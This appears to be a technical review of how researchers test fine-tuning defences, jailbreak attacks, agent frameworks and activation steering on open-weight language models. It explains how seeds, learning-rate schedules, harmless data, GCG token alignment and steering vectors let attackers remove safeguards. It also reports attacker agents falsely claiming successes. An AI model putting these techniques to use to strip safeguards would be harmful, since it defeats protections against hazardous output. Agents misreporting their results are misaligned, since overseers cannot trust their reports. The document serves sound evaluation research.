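To re-evaluate RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the developers' model, attack code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. The original code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order and used greedy decoding, so the attack had no deliberate randomness. With this setup, they reproduced the published results. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds. At two of the three learning rates from the original paper, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

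The TAR code shuffled its data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step could restore the fixed order and override the user's seed. They worked around this by shuffling the data beforehand, and ran three of the developers' attack configurations five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run for each configuration exceeded 60%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 70% without TAR, so these runs recovered most of the suppressed ability.

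In all three cases, the published value fell within the range of the five runs. The developers' results were therefore plausible, but each was a single draw from a very wide distribution.

Picking the luckiest measurement cannot explain a rise of 35 points, because WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points on a score near 60%. But five runs leave the success rate very uncertain. If exactly one of the five had succeeded, the 95% interval would run from 0.5% to 72%. That uncertainty matters for estimating the resources an attacker would need, but not for a worst-case claim, because one successful run refutes it.

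### Replacing the training code

Qi and colleagues next replaced each team's custom training code with their own, built on a widely used Hugging Face fine-tuning library. The attacks on both defences became more consistent and generally more successful. The attacks on RepNoise left the protected model as harmful as the unprotected one.

Part of the explanation may be a mistake in the original attack on RepNoise. Training examples differ in length, so the software adds filler tokens (padding) to make them equal. An attacker wants the model to learn the harmful response, but the original code also trained it to predict the prompt and the padding. Training on padding probably weakens an attack, which makes the defence look stronger. Qi and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this mistake separately.

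They also found that three quarters of the RepNoise test items appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. They kept this overlap in their main comparison to stay close to the original, then repeated the experiment with separate data and 699 new test questions. They again saw no significant difference between the protected and unprotected models after the attack.

Their comparison of the two RepNoise code bases is also imperfect. They describe the training code as the only difference, but according to their appendix, they decoded greedily with the old code and sampled responses at random with the new code. This makes it harder to tell how much of the change came from the training code, but it does not undermine the comparison between the protected and unprotected models, since both went through the same procedure.

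Developers usually fix bugs that lower their model's benchmark scores, but they have less reason to look for bugs that weaken an attack on their defence, because those bugs make the defence look better. For this reason, Qi and colleagues recommend testing defences with widely used attack implementations, although an established implementation can still be a poor match for a particular defence.

### Small changes to the attack

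An attacker who fine-tunes a model must choose the data, the learning rate and its schedule, the number of steps, and whether to train all the weights or use LoRA. Nobody can test every combination. Qi and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule in one of the original attacks on TAR, lowering the rate at the start and towards the end of training. The original attack sometimes failed, but the modified one consistently recovered most of the accuracy on WMDP-Bio with no more computation.

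Qi and colleagues arrived at this change by examining why the original attacks failed. In the first few steps, the gradients on the TAR model were very large and the training loss rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from unstable training, which an attacker with ordinary fine-tuning experience would know how to fix.

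If this is right, a score of 25% after an attack is ambiguous. The hazardous knowledge may be out of reach, or the attack may have damaged the model so badly that it would fail at everything else too. Testing general ability after each attack would help distinguish these cases. This is useful because an attack that damaged the model is worth retrying with gentler training.

Other experiments suggest that both models had kept the knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on the retain set, the text whose content TAR's developers wanted it to keep. This should not teach the model anything about weapons, yet it regained most of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. In one test these examples taught the model to adopt an absolutely obedient persona, and in another they were ordinary instructions and answers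 that earlier researchers had selected because such data tends to weaken safeguards. Neither set contained a harmful question, so the model must have kept the ability to answer harmful questions.

### What the defence did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that benign capabilities survived TAR, but Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests and found large losses. Accuracy fell from 74% to 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 55% to 21% on HumanEval, a programming test. It fell less on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66% to 55%. These figures use whichever of two prompt formats gave the better result, so the losses are not simply due to an unlucky choice of format.

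The protected model often produced garbled text, even in reply to "What is microbiology?". It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful instructions, compliance rose from 22% to 32%, possibly because the new training overwrote some of the original refusal training.

Multiple-choice tests tend to understate such damage, because a model can score well on them without writing a coherent sentence. A developer who checked only MMLU would see an 11-point drop and could reasonably accept it in exchange for safety, even though the model would be nearly useless to a user who asked for a worked solution.

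### Averaging over 28 adversaries

Tamirisa and colleagues' main results table gave the mean accuracy after 28 attacks, but these covered a narrow range. All were variants of fine-tuning. In the biosecurity tests, 20 used the same dataset with different settings, and the other 8 used three more datasets. Only 2 of the 28 used LoRA, the method both teams found effective.

Two successful attacks barely change the mean over 28 attacks. If the two LoRA attacks restored accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the mean would be 27.9%, which would look like near-perfect protection.

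Qi and colleagues point out that even an average should account for clusters of similar attacks, since twenty runs on one dataset provide much less information than twenty different kinds of attack. For a security claim, they would most emphasise the LoRA results, which the developers had published but did not emphasise in their claims.

Each of the 28 numbers also depends on the random seed. A table with one run per configuration can miss that an attack already listed succeeds with a different seed, as it did for the three configurations that Qi and colleagues repeated.

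### Training for longer

An evaluation with better seeds, code and schedules still fixes the attacker's training time. The developer must choose a defence before release, but the attacker can choose how long to train afterwards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined what happens to newer defences when the attacker keeps training.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorted them by strategy. Anchoring defences, such as RepNoise and TAR, try to stop harmful training from taking effect. Self-destruction defences let the model learn harmful behaviour but try to make it lose its general abilities as it does so, leaving it useless to the attacker. In both groups, developers design the protection around limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack.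 Zloczower and colleagues predicted that continued training would take the model beyond what the developers had prepared for.

They tested six of the fifteen defences, covering both strategies but not RepNoise or TAR. They applied each defence to four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They fine-tuned all 24 protected models on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. That made 72 runs, plus 12 on the unprotected models for comparison. At 21 checkpoints during each run, they measured the mean StrongREJECT score on 1,000 harmful prompts and accuracy on 600 general questions.

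Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The rise ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, with a mean of 0.372. The scale runs to 1, but the same attack took the unprotected Llama-3.1 only to 0.528 at the highest learning rate, so the mean rise is a large part of what this attack could achieve. The six protected versions of Llama-3.1 ended between 0.515 and 0.527 at that learning rate, so having a defence made little difference there, as did the choice of defence.

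Almost any model should become at least slightly more harmful after three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, so the count of 72 out of 72 is unsurprising. A rise of 0.022 also counts the same as one of 0.520. The runs are far from independent, since they come from 24 protected models and all use the same attack data and seed. The comparison with the unprotected models is more informative because it shows how much protection was left.

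One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr. VAA gives extra training to the safety examples that a model is most likely to forget. It kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, at all three learning rates. But the protected model started with an accuracy of 0.425 on the general questions, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr, so the developer would have to release a considerably weaker model. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether VAA would withstand a longer attack. Each run used only one seed, so another seed might break the defence even in an attack of the same length.

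In some other runs, the attack also reduced the model's general accuracy. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 at the highest learning rate, while general accuracy dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing on four-option questions, which arguably makes the model useless. With CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, on Zephyr, accuracy fell much less, from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. With a defence called Vaccine on Llama-2, the attack raised both harmfulness, from 0.013 to 0.393, and general accuracy, from 0.451 to 0.537. Harmfulness scores alone would not have shown these differences in accuracy.

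The results may not fully apply to the defences as their developers intended them. Qi and colleagues attacked models that the developers had released, whereas Zloczower and colleagues trained the protected models themselves. They used the developers' code where they could, but they adapted one method, designed to remove biology knowledge, to resist harmful requests. A poor adaptation would make a defence look weaker than it is. They also chose some defence settings using the same general questions they later used to measure capability.

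The early checkpoints are also easy to misread. Each one comes from partway through a long attack that started gently, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with a run planned to be short. If the harmfulness score is still low after 100 steps, the defence may have delayed the attack, or the attack may barely have started. Comparing the protected runs with the undefended ones helps distinguish these cases. In most of the protected runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same range of training as in the undefended runs.

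### Why "resists *N* steps" does not rank defences

Papers often summarise resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a defence survived. In one step, the training software processes a batch of examples and updates the weights once. A step with 128 examples counts the same as a step with one, although it uses far more data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collected the largest figures reported in earlier papers for attacks on biology safeguards. The table below takes four entries from that comparison, including one for an unlearning study by Łucki and colleagues (2024), and adds the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, which targeted harmful requests in general. Multiplying the steps by the batch size gives the number of examples the model sees, counting repeats.

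| Study | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 9,000 | 8 | 3,375 | 27,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The longest attack in the study by Łucki and colleagues ran for six times as many steps as the longest TAR test but showed the model about 21 times fewer examples. Zloczower and colleagues trained for nearly seven times as many steps as the TAR developers but showed the model less than half as many examples. A defence that "resists 3,000 steps" could therefore be much weaker than one that "resists 500". These example counts are rough, because O'Brien and colleagues listed the maximum in each column separately and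 the maxima may come from different experiments.

Comparing the attacks by number of examples is also inadequate, because examples vary in length. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 305 million tokens. Zloczower and colleagues cut off each example at 512 tokens, so their attack used at most 14 million. The ratio between the two attacks is about 3 in steps, 6 in examples seen and at least 22 in tokens. The table also omits the learning rate, which considerably affected how much harmfulness rose in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attack configurations are hard to compare because models, data and settings differ.

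The number of attack steps can be uncertain even for a single paper. O'Brien and colleagues say the TAR developers used at most 500 in their own tests. Qi and colleagues quote a claim of resistance up to 5,000 steps, and they list the configurations they took from the TAR paper at 1,000 steps each. These figures may refer to different experiments or versions.

A limit on steps also means little unless it covers repeated attempts. An attacker with 5,000 steps available can make one long run, or five runs of 1,000 steps with different seeds. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with different seeds for each TAR configuration and got past the defence. If a developer has tested only single runs, the claim that a defence "resists 5,000 steps" applies only to an attacker who makes one attempt.

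Computing time or money would be a better common unit, though still imperfect, since hardware and prices change. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. This was the largest budget in their comparison, whether measured by steps, examples, or steps multiplied by batch size, yet it is within reach of an attacker with fairly modest resources.

### What a failed defence shows

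The rerun of TAR with new seeds refutes the developers' broad claim about as clearly as possible, because the attacks came from their own list. An attack outside the limits the developers set supports a weaker conclusion. For example, breaking RepNoise with a very high learning rate would only confirm a limit that Rosati and colleagues had already reported.

Even when a broad claim about a defence is false, a narrower one can be true. Qi and colleagues compare this with burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which a buyer can find useful even if the safe can eventually be opened. They accept that RepNoise and TAR may still make some attacks harder, and that weaker defences could protect users who damage a safeguard by accident. The harmless-data tests on RepNoise suggest that it may not protect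 against accidental damage, but they used examples that researchers had designed or selected to undo safeguards, so typical fine-tuning data might do less harm.

The defences' developers contributed to the re-evaluation. Qi and colleagues consulted both teams to check their implementations of the methods, and thank members of both for feedback. Tamirisa and colleagues released a corrected TAR model during the study, and Qi and colleagues used it for their main results at the developers' request. Frank Rudzicz of the RepNoise team, Dan Hendrycks of the TAR team and Peter Henderson, who worked on the re-evaluation, later joined Casper and colleagues in writing a survey of open problems, which says that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. The survey was not a reply to the re-evaluation, but it suggests that the people involved now agree on a good deal.

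Resistance to fine-tuning also does not guarantee resistance to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, retrained TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, and found both weaker against kinds of attack that earlier evaluations had left out, although TAR generally resisted them better than SEAM.

These results leave open whether some defences can withstand attacks within a realistic budget. RepNoise, TAR and the six defences in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments all start from a model that has already learned the unwanted behaviour or knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, and fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise their scores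 on hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on the same unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, which the team had applied to an already trained model for comparison. This is what one would expect if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and circuit breaking had only hidden it.

The lessons of the earlier re-evaluations also apply to this result. O'Brien and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation of four fine-tuning runs, two of which used LoRA, so their plots do not show the most successful run. None of their models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a prompt containing the relevant biology text. The effectiveness of filtering may also depend heavily on how developers carry it out. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They note that developers often do not report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard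 to explain why the results differ.

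## Controlled experiments on episode design and scoring

The re-evaluations of RepNoise and TAR mainly changed how researchers ran the attack. Researchers also have to design the test that follows it, and the design can change the success rate by tens of percentage points while the attack and the model stay the same. Each test, or episode, involves at least eight choices:

| Choice | How it can change the result |
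|---|---|
| Prompt set | Models refuse some requests more firmly than others, and a defence does better on prompts that resemble its training data |
| System message (instructions placed before the conversation) | It is part of the model's input, so adding or removing it can make refusal more or less likely |
| Chat template | A model trained with one arrangement of control tokens can behave differently with another |
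| Turns and attempts | Extra turns let an attacker build on earlier replies, and extra attempts give more chances to succeed |
| When the intervention is active | Steering can affect the request, the reply or both |
| Output length | A short limit can cut off a late refusal or a late answer |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first success credits the attack with its best attempt, while scoring only the last attempt can miss an earlier success |
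| Judge | Judges draw the line in different places and make different mistakes |

The timing of an intervention matters mainly for activation steering, because fine-tuned weights affect everything the model processes. Researchers can steer only while the model writes its reply, or also while it processes the request. If they steer during the request, the altered activations stay in memory and influence every word of the reply. In a longer conversation, they can steer in every turn or only in the last. Two papers that use the same steering direction and strength can therefore test different interventions.

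Output length matters because a model may agree at first and then switch to a safe answer, or open with a warning and then comply. Beyer and colleagues found no common standard, with some researchers fixing how much the model writes and others fixing how much the judge reads. They prefer to judge the whole reply, up to the point where the model ends its turn, because that is closest to what a user would get.

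Prompt sets can also favour particular models through the target texts that come with them. Many attacks search for an input that makes the model begin with a set phrase, nearly always "Sure, here...". Beyer and colleagues measured how likely various models were to begin this way when given a harmless request for a blog post. Several models with extra safety training assigned the phrase an extremely low probability even for this request, probably because their training data contained similar phrases. Such a model can resist every attack that uses these targets and still be easy to break in another way. R2D2, a model trained to withstand one of these attacks, was fairly resistant to others with the same targets but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt.

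### One attack in six set-ups

Beyer and colleagues tested how much the set-up matters with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. They ran it against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 100 prompts of HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. Every set-up was a genuine attempt at a correct implementation. They varied the chat template, the number format of the weights, and the filter that removes strings an ordinary user could not enter:

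| Chat template | Token filter | Number format | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | BF16 | 85% |
| Meta's recommendation | Standard | BF16 | 78% |
| Meta's recommendation | Strict | BF16 | 77% |
| Meta's recommendation | Non-ASCII characters allowed | BF16 | 73% |
| Meta's recommendation | Strict | 8-bit integers | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | BF16 | 47% |

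The set-ups with a system message ranged from 71% to 85%, but the highest and lowest differ in both template and number format. The 8-bit model is 6 points lower than the BF16 model with the same template and filter, not 14 points lower as Beyer and colleagues describe it. With only 100 prompts, gaps of 6 or 8 points could easily be chance, but the fall from 77% to 47% without the system message is much too large to be chance.

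Removing the system message made the model harder to attack, which is surprising because developers often use system messages to tell a model how to behave. Beyer and colleagues do not explain this result, and other models may well react differently. The correct setting also depends on the model. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, the same team left out the system message because the developer recommended this. A harness that treated both models alike would therefore test one of them in an unintended configuration.

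The Llama 2 experiment shows how a small mistake can weaken an attack. Llama-2-7B-Chat begins each reply with a token that stands for a blank space. GCG is designed to raise the probability of a target phrase, but the usual software does not put this blank before the phrase. If researchers forget to add the blank, the search has to stop the model from producing a token that it almost always produces, which is much harder than changing ordinary words. After 250 search steps on 100 HarmBench prompts, the attack reached 91% with the blank and 63% without it.

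The mistake causes no error message, and the blank usually disappears when software converts tokens into readable text. Researchers would see only a lower success rate and might conclude that the model was fairly robust. They can find the problem by comparing the target with the model's replies token by token.

### Which effects apply to changed weights and activations

These experiments all concern prompt attacks. Beyer and colleagues include changes to the weights in their definition of an attack, but they did not repeat the set-up comparisons with fine-tuning or steering. Some effects should carry over to those methods more than others.

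The template and system message should still matter, because a modified model receives its input in the same way as the original. If a fine-tuning attack uses different templates for training and testing, the test may miss part of what the model learned. For steering, the template can change the intervention, because researchers compute a direction from activations at chosen token positions, and another template may put different tokens there. Ability tests can also depend on the format, which is why the TAR re-evaluation tried two formats and kept the better result. But there is no reason to expect the same 30-point effect, because GCG has to find a new string for each request, whereas fine-tuning may change the model so thoroughly that the system message hardly matters.

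Token alignment matters just as much for attacks on input embeddings that optimise for a target phrase. It probably matters less for fine-tuning, since a model can learn to omit a blank from a few examples. Fine-tuning can have a similar problem, though, and the RepNoise code, for example, trained the model on padding.

The token filter is mostly irrelevant to an attacker who has the weights and can feed in any tokens. An evaluation that applies the filter tests what ordinary users could do, so omitting it may be the right choice for open-weight models.

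Rules about attempts, output length and judging apply to any attack that produces text to be scored. Judging is arguably a bigger problem after an intervention than after a prompt attack, because the intervention can change how the model writes.

### One scored attempt or many

Researchers traditionally allow GCG and PAIR different numbers of attempts. With GCG, they optimise one string and score a single reply. PAIR generates up to 60 replies per request and stops early if one succeeds. Beyer and colleagues call these single-trial and many-trial attacks and argue that papers must clearly distinguish them.

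Giving both attacks the same number of scored replies would not make the comparison entirely fair, because they use different amounts of computation. With default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the network) and 500 backward passes for each request. PAIR needs about 60,000 forward passes, plus the judging, so it gets 60 times as many scored replies for roughly a quarter of the computation. The number of queries matters for a closed model because the company running it could notice dozens of similar requests and block the sender. Nobody monitors a downloaded model, so computation is the more relevant limit for open weights.

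For the GCG results above, Beyer and colleagues departed from the traditional rule by scoring the string after each search step and counting a success if any version worked. Their 77% success rate is therefore not comparable with a GCG rate from a paper that scored only the final string, even if the model, prompts and judge are identical.

A score taken over many trials also hides how reliably an attack works. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack can have a high success rate and still fail to reproduce consistently. This inconsistency matters less to someone who needs one good answer and can recognise it than to someone who wants a model that always complies.

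Judge errors make many-trial scores harder to trust. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless replies as harmful. With one attempt per request, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 2% of the time. If an attacker makes 60 attempts and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 0.70.

The same safe model would now appear to fail on 70% of requests. An attack that really succeeded on 20% of requests would score about 76%, because the judge would also wrongly count 70% of the remaining 80% as successes. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 60 attempts, the judge could misjudge at most about one in 1,200 harmless replies.

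A judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because it may repeatedly misclassify replies to the same unusual request. If all its errors fell on the same 2% of requests, 60 attempts per request would still produce false successes on only that 2%. The true inflation should lie between this case and the one with fully independent errors.

A quick manual check of random replies can also miss the judge's errors. If a person reads 100 harmless replies and the judge has labelled all of them correctly, its error rate on such replies could still be as high as 3%. Reading the reply that counted as a success for each request is more efficient, because a test with 100 requests produces at most 100 of these, however many attempts the attacker made. This check removes false successes but may underestimate the attack, because if the harness stops as soon as the judge reports a success, a false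 success prevents later attempts that might have worked.

### When two judges disagree

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on the same replies. One was the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that answers yes or no. The other was a smaller Gemma model that gives StrongREJECT scores, where a score above 0.5 counted as a success. They ran ten attacks against 25 models with 300 HarmBench prompts and collected 5,269,564 replies. Some runs did not finish, but this matters little for the comparison because both judges scored the same replies.

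The StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The size of the difference varied, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models, and it differed clearly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Because the difference is not constant, the choice of judge can change the ranking of attacks and models. An attack that beats another by 10 points under one judge can lose to it under the other.

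With so many replies, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show which judge was right, because no humans labelled the replies. By any single definition of harm, at least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

Human labels are available for a smaller case, in which Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. According to automated results that Beyer and colleagues read off a published chart, o1 gave safe replies 87.5% of the time and Claude 78.9%, a difference that would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.4%. In the human check, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the probability rose to 38%. The automated judge had underestimated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than 5, which accounts for most of the apparent difference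 between them.

Similar distortions are likely after an intervention. Judges learn from examples of model replies, and a fine-tuned or steered model may write in a way that those examples don't cover. It may repeat itself, switch topics abruptly, or sound compliant without giving any real information. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary refusals but 15% of garbled replies. An attack that only made the model's replies garbled would then seem to raise harmful compliance from 1% to 15%. A judge can also understate harmful compliance if it misses harmful answers written in an unfamiliar style.

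Defences can cause the same problem. Circuit breaking, for example, is a defence that disrupts the activations behind harmful replies. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that found more false positives for models protected this way than for ordinary models. A comparison that relied only on the judge would make the protected model look more vulnerable than it is.

Another design choice is which text the judge receives. In their formal definition, Xu and colleagues give the judge the reply and the original harmful request, but not the rewritten prompt that the attacker sent. Rewriting can disguise a request so much that a judge could not tell from the rewritten prompt what the attacker wanted. Fine-tuning and steering attacks usually leave the request unchanged, which makes the choice simpler.

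### The 612-cell study

Episode design can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested this without any attack, comparing three open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral v0.3 and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Each benchmark used a fixed set of 292 or 295 items, and all models ran in a 4-bit number format, which lets them fit on consumer hardware.

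The team varied four choices:

- four prompt templates, including one that asks the model to reason step by step;
- greedy decoding or random sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7;
- zero, three or five worked examples in the prompt;
- scoring the text that the model writes, or comparing the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of answers.

Probability scoring ran only with greedy decoding, which left 48 set-ups per model on each of four benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs allowed only probability scoring and had 12 set-ups per model. Three models give 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 combinations, or cells. Each cell that uses random sampling averages five seeds.

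For each pair of models A and B, Li and colleagues counted the set-ups in which A scored higher (*N*₊) and those in which B scored higher (*N*₋). Their flip rate is

min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / total number of set-ups.

The rate is zero if the order never reverses and 50% if the set-ups split evenly. The table gives the rate for the least stable pair on each benchmark and the number of different rankings of the three models, out of a possible six. The last two columns leave out the step-by-step template and the higher temperature, which have weaker precedents in standard benchmarking.

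| Benchmark | Flip rate, all set-ups | Rankings | Flip rate, core set-ups | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 5 | 40.7% | 4 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 4 | 40.7% | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 5 | 44.4% | 4 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 6 | 33.3% | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | 3 | 0% | 2 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the set-up. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 set-ups reversed the majority verdict on one pair of models. Some of this instability comes from mixing probability scoring with scoring of written answers, since a model may give the correct answer a high probability and still write something else. All 12 TruthfulQA set-ups that used probability scoring gave the same ranking. With written answers alone, the flip rate was still 36.1%.

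The flip rate does not measure the size of a reversal. If two models are almost equally good, a difference of one question can swap them, and a reader could reasonably treat them as tied. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also tested four set-ups on three different 80% samples of the TruthfulQA items and got the same rankings each time, apart from a tie, which suggests that the rankings did not depend on a few particular questions. In a separate check with 16-bit weights, 17 of 18 rankings stayed the same, although one model's XSTest score moved by 20.7 points.

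Interactions, such as a template that helps one model and harms another, accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation in scores from written answers, so readers can't correct for these effects by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The main effects of template, decoding and examples together explained more variation than the choice of model on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, but less on TruthfulQA. These shares are rough because they come from only three models.

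Different software packages can give different scores even when their settings look the same. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 through three popular packages (lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect AI) with nominally identical settings, and the scores spanned 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each package drew its own 300 questions and scored answers differently. For example, one compared the probabilities of full answers, and another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The team therefore attributes the gap to different implementations of the task, but does not claim to know which detail caused it. They reran the whole study after an audit found eight problems in their own software, most importantly that it had cut off some prompts.

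The study leaves out jailbreaks, multi-turn tests and agents, and covers only three small models in one in-house harness. The team also chose the set-ups by hand, so the 47.9% flip rate is not an estimate of how often published rankings are wrong. For attack research, the result casts much more doubt on close comparisons, such as a 5-point lead of one defence over another, than on large effects, such as a rise in harmful compliance from 5% to 80%.

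### Agents and longer episodes

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop and responds to their results. The program around it adds another layer of software to the episode. This program assembles each request, describes the tools, stores the history and determines whether the loop continues. Developers often call it a harness, but "agent framework" avoids confusion with the evaluation harness that runs and scores the test.

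The cybersecurity firm Lasso Security studied how much the framework matters when a model acts as the attacker. The findings come from a company study described in two trade-press articles, not from a research paper. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026), the firm ran the same five models in two frameworks, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, with the same instructions, targets and available tool. Each pairing of model and framework attempted 20 missions against simulated applications five times, for 1,000 runs in total.

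The two frameworks turned identical inputs into different requests. In deepagents, about 7,000 characters of the framework's own instructions followed the researchers' system message. The Claude framework added a short identity statement before the message and put most of its other instructions in the tool descriptions. The total length was similar, at roughly 37,000 and 40,000 characters. The difference also affected a content filter, which blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks under deepagents and none on the same missions under the Claude framework.

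The deepagents and Claude frameworks produced almost the same average success rate, but an individual model's rate could differ greatly between them. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports a rate of about 24% for Kimi K2.6 under deepagents and 1% under the Claude framework, while Claude Sonnet 5's rate hardly changed. Kimi's attacks lasted 14.3 turns on average under deepagents but only 1.0 under the Claude framework, because translating that framework's Anthropic message format for Kimi ended the attacks early. A researcher who saw only the 1% might have wrongly judged Kimi a harmless attacker.

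The attackers also often misjudged whether they had succeeded. TechTalks reports that 155 of their 303 claimed successes were false and that they missed 30 real ones. Lasso's engineer put the self-reported success rate at 42% and the true rate at 25%. Together, the counts and percentages fit about 720 runs better than 1,000, so the percentages may describe a subset. For secret-extraction tests, the engineer recommends planting a known string and checking for an exact match, which removes the judge's discretion.

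Studies of agent safety have found a similar pattern. *AgentCanary* (2026) compares eight open-weight models in three frameworks, with the same tasks and judge. The frameworks' average security scores were 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3, but individual models' scores differed by up to 15 points between frameworks, and the best framework depended on the model. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), switching frameworks changed one model's attack success rate more than fourfold. The ranking also changed, with GLM-5.2 the safest model in one framework and MiniMax M3 the safest in two others. The direction of the differences was more consistent in *AgentHazard* (2026), where attack success rates were higher in OpenClaw and IFlow than in Claude Code.

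Changes within a single framework can also affect results. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one coding framework. One gave the model the full history, while the other shortened old tool results and reacted when the work stalled. Task success differed between the two, even with the same model weights. This result concerns ability, but many agent attacks require the model to complete a task, so the choice of configuration could also change their success rates.

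*Trojan Horse* (2026), by contrast, replayed the same attacks on different pairs of model and framework and found that the outcome depended mostly on the model and less on the framework. These results are averages over several versions of the attack and several source agents, and averages can hide large shifts for particular pairs, as they did in *AgentCanary*. The model may well matter more overall while the framework still decides some comparisons. A test of a fine-tuned or steered agent therefore needs the unmodified model in the same framework as its baseline. If fine-tuning or steering also disrupts the format of tool calls, the episode may end early, and a low attack success rate could mean only that the agent stopped working.

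## Cross-model experiments on activation steering

In the agent tests, a framework that suited one model could severely impair another's performance. Activation steering has a similar problem, because settings that work well in one model may have no effect in a second and make a third produce gibberish. Researchers who conclude that the second model resists steering may only have tested it with poor settings.

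### The steering equation

The simplest form of steering replaces an activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Here *h* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token, *v* is a direction (a list of the same length), and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Researchers usually estimate *v* from contrasting examples. They run some texts that show a behaviour and some that don't through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

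*v* = mean(*h* with the behaviour) − mean(*h* without it).

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a widely used version of activation steering, uses pairs of prompts that repeat the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's therefore cancels out most of the unrelated content.

Removing a direction uses another formula, *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v̂*)*v̂*, where *v̂* is *v* rescaled to length 1. This subtracts the component of *h* along *v̂*, so it has no strength setting.

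To repeat a steering experiment, readers need to know the layer, the token positions, the examples used to compute *v* and the model revision, as well as α. Each layer does a different calculation, and the same layer number can be at different depths in different models. Layer 20 is about halfway through Gemma-2-9B but three quarters of the way through the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Papers can be unclear about token positions. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) write in one place that they steer the prompt tokens and in another that they steer the tokens after the prompt. A direction from one model revision may not work in a later one.

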